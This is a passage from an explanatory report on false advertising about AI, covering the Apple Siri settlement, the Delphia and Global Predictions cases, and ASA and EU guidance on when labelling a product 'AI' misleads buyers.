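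The settlement is not yet final. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 17 July, sets the final hearing for 29 September 2027. It states that preliminary approval is not a finding or admission of liability, and that the court has not decided the merits. The case shows what buyers complained about and what Apple was willing to pay to settle, but not how a judge would have ruled on the advertisements.

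Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), also from a law firm, describes the Apple case as one about timing. If Apple had delivered the same features when the phones went on sale, the main complaint would not have arisen, even though Siri would have been no more intelligent than it was when they arrived late.

### Can the word "AI" itself be false?

These cases suggest that companies get into trouble for false statements about what a product contains or does, not for calling a narrow system intelligent. McDermott's test of replacing an impressive name with a neutral one supports this. If Apple had called its features "G0034" and advertised them as available now, buyers would have had the same complaint. Delphia's statement would also have been false if it had said only that "software" used clients' data to choose investments.

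The test gives a less clear result for Global Predictions. If we change "AI-driven forecasts" to "computer-generated forecasts", the claim becomes much weaker and might be true, so the word "AI" seems to add something that can be false.

In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority's *AI as a marketing term* likewise tells marketers not to claim that a product uses AI when it doesn't. They also need evidence for any performance claim, including that an AI product works better than one without AI. Marketers cannot excuse a false claim by blaming the developer or saying that they didn't understand the technology.

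The ASA also warns that using an AI tool during development does not put AI in the product. This matters more now that AI writes so much software. If a language model writes a payroll program, the program may contain only fixed rules. EU law does consider how developers built a system, but it requires the learning to produce the system's own way of generating outputs. Unlike a trained spam filter, which still contains what it learned, the payroll program contains only the rules that the language model wrote.

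Loeb & Loeb identify a similar risk when a company credits AI with features that it doesn't materially drive. Suppose a washing machine chooses the right cycle every time by following six rules that an engineer wrote, and the maker calls it "AI-powered". The machine performs as advertised, but a regulator could still object to the label. This is a partial counterexample, since the word "AI" itself would be the false claim. But the regulator would be objecting to the machine's technology, not its narrowness. A machine that had learned to choose cycles from thousands of loads of laundry would be just as narrow, and the label would be much easier to defend.

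None of these cases involved a regulator that accepted that a product contained AI and did everything its maker said, but still objected to the word "intelligence" because the product did only one thing or understood nothing. The cases are too few to rule out such an objection, and most ended in settlements, so they give little guidance on how a court would interpret the word. The experiments on the name suggest that it can make software seem humanlike. A regulator could in principle treat that impression as a false claim, but it would be hard to prove. American law generally tolerates puffery, which is vague praise that no reasonable buyer would take as a statement of fact. "Intelligent" may often count as puffery, unlike a factual claim such as "available now".

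The hardest disputes would be about borderline products. A shop might buy an "AI forecasting" program that predicts each day's sales by averaging past sales. The European Commission says such simple predictors may technically use machine learning, but it doesn't count them as AI systems under the Act. The Act doesn't govern the use of "AI" in advertisements, and the ASA's advice doesn't define the term, so a regulator who wanted to call the label false would first have to choose a definition. A claim that the program was 95% accurate would be easier to challenge, because anyone could compare its forecasts with the shop's sales.
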